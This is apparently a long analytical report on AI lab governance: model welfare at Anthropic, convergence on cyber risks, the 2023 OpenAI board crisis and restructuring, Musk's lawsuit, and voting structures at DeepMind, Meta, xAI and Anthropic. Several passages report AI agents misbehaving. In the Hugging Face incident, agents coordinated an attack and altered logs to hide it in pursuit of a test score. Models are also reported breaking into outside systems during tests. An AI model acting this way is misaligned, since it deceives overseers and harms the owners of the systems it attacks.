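Anthropic's work on its models' welfare began as research and has since led to rules on how people may treat them. It hired a researcher to work on the subject in 2024, and in August 2025 it gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. In February 2026 it held a "retirement interview" with Claude Opus 3, a model it was withdrawing, and gave it a blog after it expressed a wish to keep publishing its reflections. In October it announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. The ban covers only extreme cases and exempts research, dark fiction and ordinary frustration.

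Suleyman thinks all this is a mistake. In a podcast interview he called protecting models' welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). In his September essay, he argues that Claude's expressions of uncertainty about its moral status are no evidence of an inner life, because Claude is repeating what Anthropic trained it on, a document that describes that status as uncertain. He also argues that Anthropic makes users more likely to see Claude as a person by encouraging it to behave like an ethical person with values and preferences. And he thinks consciousness probably requires a living body that has to keep itself alive, which a language model does not have.

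The first argument is right that Claude's statements about its own consciousness are poor evidence, but Anthropic largely agrees. It wrote in the same constitution that it does not treat these statements as evidence, because the training data contaminates them. Anthropic is cautious because nobody has a settled theory of consciousness. Suleyman concedes that the science is unsettled, although he opens his essay by stating flatly that AIs are not conscious. He and Anthropic still disagree about how to act on a small and unknown probability that they are.

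Suleyman's argument about control does not depend on whether Claude is conscious. He points to the Hugging Face incident, in which roughly 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, coordinated an attack and altered their logs to hide it. He asks what such agents would do if they also believed that people were imprisoning them unjustly. But those agents were OpenAI's models, and they attacked to get a high score on a test, without any belief in their own rights. The incident shows that agents can be hard to contain, but not that welfare training makes them harder to contain. Anthropic could reply that a model that expects decent treatment has less reason to resist its developers. A lab could test both claims by training two copies of a model, one with the passages on welfare and one without, and comparing how they respond to being shut down.

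In a post on 1 November, Suleyman demanded that anyone with evidence that an AI is conscious enough to deserve welfare publish it immediately, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅, *微软AI负责人警告：别让AI拥有自己的意识*, 2026). The demand is reasonable, but Anthropic does not claim to have such evidence.

Beliefs explain this disagreement better than they explain most of the others. No law requires welfare measures, few customers ask for them, and both companies sell mainly to businesses that want reliable software. Suleyman also did not invent his view recently to use against a competitor. In August 2025, when he already worked for Microsoft, he published an essay arguing that companies should build AI for people, not to be a person. Five months later, Anthropic published the version of its constitution that he now attacks.

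The disagreement over model welfare also involves few resources. Anthropic needed very little to end a few abusive conversations and interview an old model, so a handful of convinced people could get their way without taking chips from anyone. The superalignment team had asked for much more. Suleyman's beliefs also have limited effect at Microsoft. He can keep welfare considerations out of the models his division trains, but he evidently cannot stop the company from selling a model whose training he considers dangerous. Microsoft offers Claude to its own customers and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

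### Where the labs converged

All six American companies in the table list cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons as risks, whatever their leaders think about AI taking over. Meta listed them while LeCun was its chief AI scientist. This agreement is evidence against the idea that each leader's worldview decides which risks a lab guards against. Most people who doubt that AI could want anything still accept that terrorists could misuse it.

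But the companies did not draw up their lists independently. METR proposed such policies in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write them, and four more joined later. A company drafting a framework in 2025 could copy the headings from earlier ones. The European Union's code of practice and California's law then made some of the contents nearly compulsory.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, is stronger evidence of convergence because it had not published a framework. When it announced its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material about hacking from the training data and from the exercises used in reinforcement learning. In *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, Baptista (2026) reported that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar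 version that kept the material. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) thought it unusual for a product launch to describe a deliberately weakened skill so frankly.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model scored 33%. The new model's score rose by 48 points and would have risen by 57.5 without the cut, so Moonshot made a real but modest sacrifice of about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot also aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a relative standard that leaves it free to match any model that is already available.

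Moonshot had reasons to do this that were unrelated to its leaders' worldview. A company that publishes weights cannot take them back, and the UK's AI Security Institute had warned that open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reported. American and British government testers had found that the safeguards on the earlier Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, according to TechInformed. A week before the launch, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware. A week is too short to retrain a model, so the proposal itself cannot have caused the decision, but Moonshot may have known it was coming.

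DeepSeek, the other prominent Chinese developer of open models, says little about danger, but outsiders have prompted it to do safety work. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely gives interviews, and they are mostly about research and openness. Before *Nature* published the paper on DeepSeek's R1 model in September 2025, the company added information about the model's safety in response to reviewers.

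By late 2026, companies with very different leaders were acting more alike on hacking than on any other danger. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, and Moonshot was weakening its own model's hacking skills. Hacking already had victims, and engineers could measure it with a benchmark, unlike extinction or machine consciousness.

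## The OpenAI board and its chief executive, 2023–2026

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days he was reinstated, and three of the four had agreed to leave the board. OpenAI's founders had given the board the power to overrule investors, and if necessary the chief executive, for the sake of safe AI. The episode is important evidence about whether formal rules can restrain the leader of a frontier lab, but the conclusions to draw from it depend on why the directors acted and how well they had prepared.

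### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI began as a charity. When it created a for-profit company in 2019, it put the charity's board in charge, rather than directors elected by shareholders as at most companies. OpenAI wrote at the time that the company's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this obligation came before their own returns. Microsoft invested $13 billion but did not get a seat on the charity's board, according to The Fletcher School.

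*Non-profit motives*, an article written within days of the dismissal, lists the six directors. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI. The three independent members were Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. A majority of the board could add or remove directors, and the board was "answerable only to itself". Investors could not vote directors out, though state attorneys general could take a charity's directors to court.

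Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. It had not seemed feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were not "obviously friendly" with Altman. This new majority was fragile. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI, and Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board. If an ally of Altman had replaced her, the board would have been split three to three.

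### Five days in November

The directors told Altman on a video call that Friday that he was fired. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned from the company that evening. Microsoft heard the news minutes before the public did.

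Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think this was such a case. That weekend the board also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were a lot more supportive. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

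On Sunday night, after negotiations over Altman's return failed, the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group at the company. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. He later testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

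Microsoft had no vote, but its offer made the employees' threat credible. It had a licence to use OpenAI's models, owned the data centres they ran on, and promised to match the employees' pay, so the employees could have left and carried on with much the same work. They also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and were unlikely to go ahead if most of the staff left.

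The directors had nothing comparable to offer and no way to make anyone stay. They could still refuse to resign, and they used that power to get some concessions. Under the agreement they reached on Tuesday night, Altman returned without his board seat and accepted an investigation. D'Angelo remained a director, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

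The letter is poor evidence of what employees thought about AI safety. They could have signed it because they admired Altman, wanted to sell shares, or were angry that the board had explained so little.

### Safety or candour

Shear wrote within days that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, contradicting what many people assumed at the time, that the directors had dismissed him for moving too fast. OpenAI's chief operating officer had told staff much the same as Shear on the Saturday.

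Documents and testimony mostly support them. Before the vote, Sutskever sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo they had requested. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not tell Altman because he thought that Altman, if he learned of the board's discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear".

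Most of the known complaints concerned management. For example, Sutskever alleged that Altman had told him and another senior researcher conflicting things about how OpenAI would be run. One complaint touched on safety. In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about a lawyer's opinion on the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that reviewed new models before release. Under questioning, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the panel, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

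He had got this story and most of his other evidence, including nearly all the screenshots, from Murati. He did not check her accounts with the other people involved, and when the lawyers asked why, he said it had not occurred to him. He still believed what he had written, but said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Toner gave safety somewhat more weight. She said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that they had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, and the directors who commissioned the investigation had gained their seats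 through the agreement that brought Altman back.

Sutskever connected the two grounds when he testified at the trial of Musk's suit in 2026. According to the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, he said that Altman's conduct did not help to achieve "any grand goal", including building AGI safely. This testimony could have cost him money because he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but he also ran a competing laboratory.

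Safety was at most an indirect reason for Altman's dismissal. Directors who meet a few times a year depend on executives to tell them what a model can do, so they cannot oversee its safety if they cannot believe the chief executive. But there is no good evidence that the four directors who dismissed Altman wanted to stop a particular model or change the research agenda. The dispute was about whether he told the truth, so it doesn't show what would happen if a board overruled a leader's judgement about a danger.

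### What replaced the old structure

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's later restructuring to Altman's removal and return. Investors' demands explain the restructuring at least as well. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would become debt unless the company converted to a more traditional for-profit business, according to The Fletcher School. That December OpenAI wrote that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It proposed that the company run itself while the nonprofit funded work in health care, education and science.

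The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities in their states. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review in October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings and Rob Bonta of California pressed OpenAI to leave the nonprofit in control, and in 2025 it agreed.

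OpenAI completed its recapitalisation, an exchange of old ownership rights for ordinary shares, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the people affected alongside shareholders' returns. Most of this table follows the comparison of the old and new structures in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, campaigners who had opposed the original plan.

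| | November 2023 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | The nonprofit's board managed it | The nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors |
| Removal of directors | A majority of the nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board, or two thirds of shareholders' votes |
| Directors' duty on safety and security | The mission comes first | They may consider only the mission |
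| Directors' duty on other matters | The mission comes first | They weigh the mission against shareholders' and others' interests |
| Investors' profits | Capped | No cap |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right for the nonprofit |

The conditions give the most explicit power to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and see the same information as its directors. Under the agreement the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This puts the decision with a body partly separate from the company, unlike the DuPont pledge of the 1970s, which let the company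 decide when its promise applied.

This power has limits. For the committee's other powers, the agreement refers to a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but its clearest power is over releases, and some of the danger now arises before release. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested. In September 2026, Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that Kolter had said nothing publicly about such incidents. OpenAI did pause some of its training that autumn.

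The two boards also share most of their members. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors, including Altman, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Foundation's power to replace the company's directors matters little if the people who hold it would be replacing themselves for decisions they made. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control illusory because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". Altman's dismissal in 2023 is an obvious counterexample, though his reinstatement supports Weissman's conclusion.

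Shareholders can now remove directors whom they think too devoted to the mission, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation chooses the replacements. When the recapitalisation closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If each share carries one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take two thirds of all the votes from the 74% it did not own:

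66.7 / 74 = 0.90, or nine tenths of the other shareholders' votes

Nobody could have assembled that majority without Microsoft, so the risk to the Foundation's control was small at the start. New investment may have changed the percentages since.

The Foundation's wealth may be a greater risk. Its stake was worth about $130 billion, and it will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI Group was worth about $500 billion at the time, so a tenfold rise would value it at roughly $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. Not For Private Gain warns that this financial interest could bias the committee towards speed. The old board had less to lose because the nonprofit reportedly owned about 2% of the company, though it also had the right to any profits above the investors' caps.

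The new rules would also give little help to a board that wanted to dismiss the chief executive, as the board did in 2023. Directors must ignore shareholders' interests when deciding safety and security issues, but a chief executive's dishonesty towards colleagues may not count as such an issue. If it doesn't, the company's directors would have to consider how much dismissing him would cost investors.

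Both attorneys general can monitor the arrangement. Senior managers must be available to meet with the California attorney general's office every quarter, and the nonprofit must give that office 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the company's control or mission. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but no power to veto the change.

The 2026 appointments reflect both of the board's duties. In July, David Vélez, who runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, took this as a sign that OpenAI was preparing to go public, possibly in 2027.

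In September Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. While working at OpenAI, he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. Directors chosen for their loyalty to Altman would probably not have picked him, but one director with these concerns cannot outvote the others.

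Christiano's arrival may also help OpenAI meet a deadline. Delaware gave OpenAI a year from the recapitalisation to have at least two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board, and Christiano would be the second if he serves only on the Foundation's board. California's version is stricter because it requires the second to be a "current" director, and Christiano was not a director in October 2025.

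### Musk's lawsuit

Musk asked a court to remove Altman from his post, which the board had failed to do. He also asked it to remove Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026). Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He argued that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves and broken a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for the charity's purpose.

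The case reopened a dispute from 2017. By then the founders had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money to compete, and they were negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. In an email that September, which the litigation made public, Sutskever and Brockman told him that his terms could give him absolute control over AGI, although OpenAI existed to prevent anyone from having such control. They also questioned why Altman wanted to be chief executive and whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk left the board in 2018.

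These documents support OpenAI's argument that Musk had accepted a for-profit company and objected to not controlling it. They could also help Musk, because Altman's reply and a diary in which Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to convert OpenAI without Musk suggest that the founders knew they were giving him assurances. The emails also show that Sutskever distrusted Altman's motives six years before he voted to dismiss him, so he did not invent his doubts to justify the vote. But in 2017 he and Brockman also had a personal interest in stopping Musk from taking most of the company.

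The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, when OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to the Associated Press (2026). On 18 May nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims.

A statute of limitations sets how long someone can wait before suing. The small technology site devtake gives the cut-off dates for the three claims as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. The first two are three and two years before Musk filed his federal suit, and the third is three years before he added Microsoft to it. Musk's lawyers emphasised Microsoft's $10 billion deal of 2023, which was within the time limits. The jurors evidently thought he had known enough to sue before then, since OpenAI had created the for-profit company openly in 2019.

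The jury did not decide the main questions of whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust and whether Altman and Brockman had broken it. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that jurors did not need to consider whether Microsoft had helped Altman and Brockman. They also did not consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business. The ruling does not prevent the attorneys general from enforcing their conditions, and California expressly reserved its rights.

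Musk called the ruling a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He was right that nobody had ruled on the merits, but an appeal would be hard to win because appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge considered the timing a factual question and thought substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

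### Weak power or poor use of it

Some people conclude from the dismissal that legal power over a lab is worth little without the support of its staff and investors. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist, argues that researchers hold the real power because so few people can do their work. An AI expert told its author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. On this view, the directors were able to replace the chief executive but lost because they could not replace 700 employees.

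The essay overstates how freely staff can use this power, though it acknowledges that leaders control the budgets and that people who resign over a lab's direction are replaced. OpenAI's superalignment team could not get the chips it had been promised, and the company survived the team's break-up. Employees won in 2023 because almost all of them wanted the same thing at the same time and because Microsoft was ready to hire them. They were also trying to restore a chief executive, and it is much harder to imagine 700 people giving up a share sale to restrain one.

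The other lesson is that the board had enough power but used it badly. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the directors were inexperienced. They relied largely on evidence from one executive, which Sutskever had not checked. They then appointed her to run the company without securing her public support. They also left employees wondering for three days what Altman had done. If the board had cited even two or three specific falsehoods by Altman, some employees might not have signed the letter.

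Better preparation would have been risky, however. If Altman had learned of the plan, he might have won over a director or had one removed. Publishing the evidence would have exposed Murati as its source. The directors needed allies to survive the vote, but they could not easily recruit them without losing the secrecy they needed to hold it.

Poor preparation best explains why the board lost so quickly and completely. But even a well-prepared board might have lost, because Microsoft would still have had its licence and the employees would still have wanted to sell their shares.

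The attorneys general showed that formal power can work without the support of employees or investors. They forced OpenAI to abandon a plan that its leaders and investors wanted, and neither a walkout nor a rival's job offer could have removed them from office. They also had more than a year, outside lawyers and, in Delaware's case, a financial adviser. Most importantly, OpenAI wanted to complete a deal that they could challenge in court, so delay hurt the company more than them.

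The Safety and Security Committee is in a similar position when OpenAI wants to release a model. Refusing would cost the company revenue, but Altman would keep his job and employees would keep their shares, so a revolt would be less likely than when the board dismissed him. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the committee ever refuses, because OpenAI doesn't have to announce models it decides not to release.

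## Founder shares, trusts and parent companies: who can overrule an AI lab's leader

Few AI labs have had a board like the one that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. DeepMind answers to Google, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk control the votes at the companies that own their labs, and Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. These arrangements determine who could stop a leader from acting on a mistaken belief, or on a correct one that costs investors money.

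### DeepMind and Google

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders got Google to promise to set up an ethics board. The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that a contract gave this board control of DeepMind's core technology if the lab achieved artificial general intelligence. Google never published the names of the board's members. Musk hosted the board's only known meeting in 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, his rocket company. A few months later, he helped launch OpenAI to compete with Google.

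The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had negotiated with Google for years for more autonomy. Among other things, they proposed a legal structure like a non-profit's, arguing that no single company should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks that spring, and a board of mostly senior Google executives was to review DeepMind's research instead. The founders had little to bargain with except a threat to resign, because Google already owned the whole company.

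In 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained a promise that Google would not put their technology to military use. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining its new principles. He may have changed his mind or accepted a decision he could not block. Outsiders can't tell which, because a division's leader seldom disagrees with the parent company in public.

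In August 2026 Hassabis became chairman of DeepMind and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running it. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced the change together in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which Google published as a message from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The joint announcement doesn't show who proposed the change, but it fits the formal position that Google's chief executive decides who runs DeepMind. Because Google owns the division outright, its chairman has only as much power as Google gives him.

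Google can therefore replace DeepMind's leader and block his decisions, and it did block him when he sought independence. Outside Google, only courts and governments have comparable power.

### Super-voting shares at Alphabet and Meta

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can together overrule Pichai. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has three classes of shares, which carry one vote, ten votes and no votes. Page and Brin own most of the ten-vote shares, and in 2025 they had just over half of all the votes. They gave up their executive posts in 2019 but could still replace the directors, who could then replace Pichai. They have never publicly used their votes to do so.

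Shares with extra votes are called super-voting shares. They let a founder sell most of a company and still control it. Suppose a founder owns 13 of every 100 shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote:

(13 × 10) / (13 × 10 + 87) = 130/217, or 60% of the votes

Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chairman, has about 60% of its votes, according to Webull, an investment platform. Meta's directors could dismiss him in principle, but he could then replace them, so they depend on him for their seats. Other shareholders can only make proposals, and he can defeat any he dislikes. In 2019, a proposal for an independent chairman failed even though, by one estimate, about two thirds of the outside investors who voted supported it.

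That protection has let Zuckerberg spend heavily on AI without investors' approval, but it has also let him disregard warnings about safety. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise concerns about children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

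### Musk and xAI

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024 without announcing it publicly. At about that time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. Losing the status probably changed little in practice, because the intended beneficiaries of such a corporation usually cannot sue if its directors ignore its stated purpose. In Delaware only shareholders can, and Musk was xAI's dominant shareholder.

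xAI merged with Musk's social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. SpaceX then sold shares to the public, with a dual-class structure that concentrated power in Musk, its chief executive. Investors in SpaceX now own part of an AI lab, but they cannot outvote the man who runs it. xAI's leader has changed companies twice without losing control, and there is no public record of anyone inside them blocking a decision of his about AI.

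### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's founders started with far less voting power than Zuckerberg. The seven of them had divided their holdings about equally, so none had a large stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that even their combined stake would have given them only limited influence once the public owned shares. The company therefore created a special share for them before its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026.

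Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of 26 October, describes five classes of shares. In the table, "general votes" are votes on matters put to all voting shareholders, such as electing the directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, and at most 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
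| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has one share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which has one share | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

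The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists three others: former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. The fifth seat was empty in late October.

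The founders' company, Founder LLC, initially consists of Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to cast its 50.1% of the vote. Each also owns about 240 million Class A shares, which together made up about a tenth of the company's shares. This estimate is based on a total of roughly 17 billion shares, since the 846.8 million that Anthropic put into a fund for public benefit were about 5% of the company. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away as much as 98% and still have a say over the Class F vote.

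Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the registration took effect, gives the trust and the founders the same powers as the October version. Its summary of control differs only in that Anthropic would authorise the Class E shares immediately before the offering closed rather than on its completion.

The number of shares for sale did increase. The amendment proposed 825 million, but a day later Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 980 million, with about 24 million sold by existing shareholders and the rest by the company. When the offering closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) put the total at 1,127 million. Selling more shares would have diluted the founders' votes at an ordinary company, but here it only divided the same 49.9% of the vote among more people.

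### Three disputes on a seven-seat board

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust elects four directors, and the holders of Class F and Class A shares elect the other three, including both Amodeis. The following disputes are hypothetical and assume all seven seats are filled.

In the first case, public shareholders want Anthropic to sell an image generator and try to replace Daniela Amodei with a director who agrees. Even if their candidate gets every Class A vote, they lose 50.1% to 49.9%. Four founders, who together own about 6% of the company, are enough to defeat them.

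The public could win only if the founders failed to reach a majority. The Founder LLC would then have to divide its votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 60% of Class A votes supported the new candidate, the result would be:

0.60 × 49.9% + 0.60 × 50.1% = 60%

Even then, the shareholders would have gained one of the seven seats. If they won all three seats open to them, the trust's directors would still have a majority.

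In the second dispute, the chief executive wants to release a model that the trustees consider too dangerous. The trustees cannot order him to stop. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), an unsigned newsletter, reports that under Anthropic's filing the trustees have no authority over daily management and strategy. They have to work through the board, which selects and oversees the chief executive, according to Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust*. If the four directors they elected agree with them, those directors can block the release or dismiss him by four votes to three. If one of the four sides with him, he wins by the same margin until the trustees replace that director.

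A dismissed chief executive could remain a director. The trust does not control his board seat, and the other founders could keep him in it with their 50.1%. He could lose his place in the Founder LLC if he left the company or was removed for cause, but his co-founders would still control its votes.

A vacant seat could matter even more. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May and was still vacant on 7 October. The trust's directors therefore had three of six votes. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months, the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board but had not done so, and Amodei could have won most disputes with the votes of the three directors the trust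 had not chosen.

In the third dispute, the trust's directors have dismissed the chief executive, and the founders and employees want him back. The founders cannot reverse the decision alone, because Class F has no vote on the trust's four seats. But according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

This provides a legal way to carry out a revolt like the one at OpenAI, where employees had to threaten to leave. Anthropic's employees might not need to make any threat.

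### What it takes to override the trust

The rules for overriding Anthropic's trustees have changed at least once. An earlier charter had what the company called "failsafe" provisions, which let large enough majorities of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majorities rose as the trust gained power to elect more directors. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes part of the rule, under which one way to meet the threshold until November 2025 required, among other conditions, majorities of both the founders' voting common stock and the Series A preferred stock, which early investors held.

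By September 2026 the charter no longer contained that route. loops found that shareholders could convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. Any way to dissolve the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

The October filing moved this power to Anthropic's founders and employees, who must act together to use it, according to Mowshowitz. Public investors, Amazon and Google have no part in it. The trust's strength in a quiet dispute depends on how large a majority of employees is required, a figure missing from Mowshowitz's list of main findings. The threshold may matter less in a crisis, because a workforce as united as OpenAI's was would meet almost any requirement.

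The founders' own power, held through Class F, also expires once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have left. The board would then divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, which would slow any attempt to take over the board through elections. If someone who didn't share Anthropic's mission acquired the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

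The trust has some influence short of a dismissal. Anthropic has to notify it before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives its directors time to object. A *Wall Street Journal* article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the trust as able to block important decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. So far, the trust has visibly used its power to appoint directors, such as Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis in April 2026. There is no public record of it dismissing a chief executive or stopping a model.

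Companies can also influence a lab without holding votes. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2023, yet its offer to employ the staff helped defeat the directors. Amazon's and Google's Class N shares give them no general votes at Anthropic, but both companies supply it with computing power, so its leader may still have to listen to them. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing.

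### Protection from investors

Anthropic's founders can argue that safety sometimes costs money and that public shareholders would eventually refuse to pay. The company limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. It has also declined to build image and video generators, which it called "commercially attractive", so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. It warned buyers of its shares that such decisions might reduce the shares' value. A shareholder majority could have elected directors who promised to reverse those decisions.

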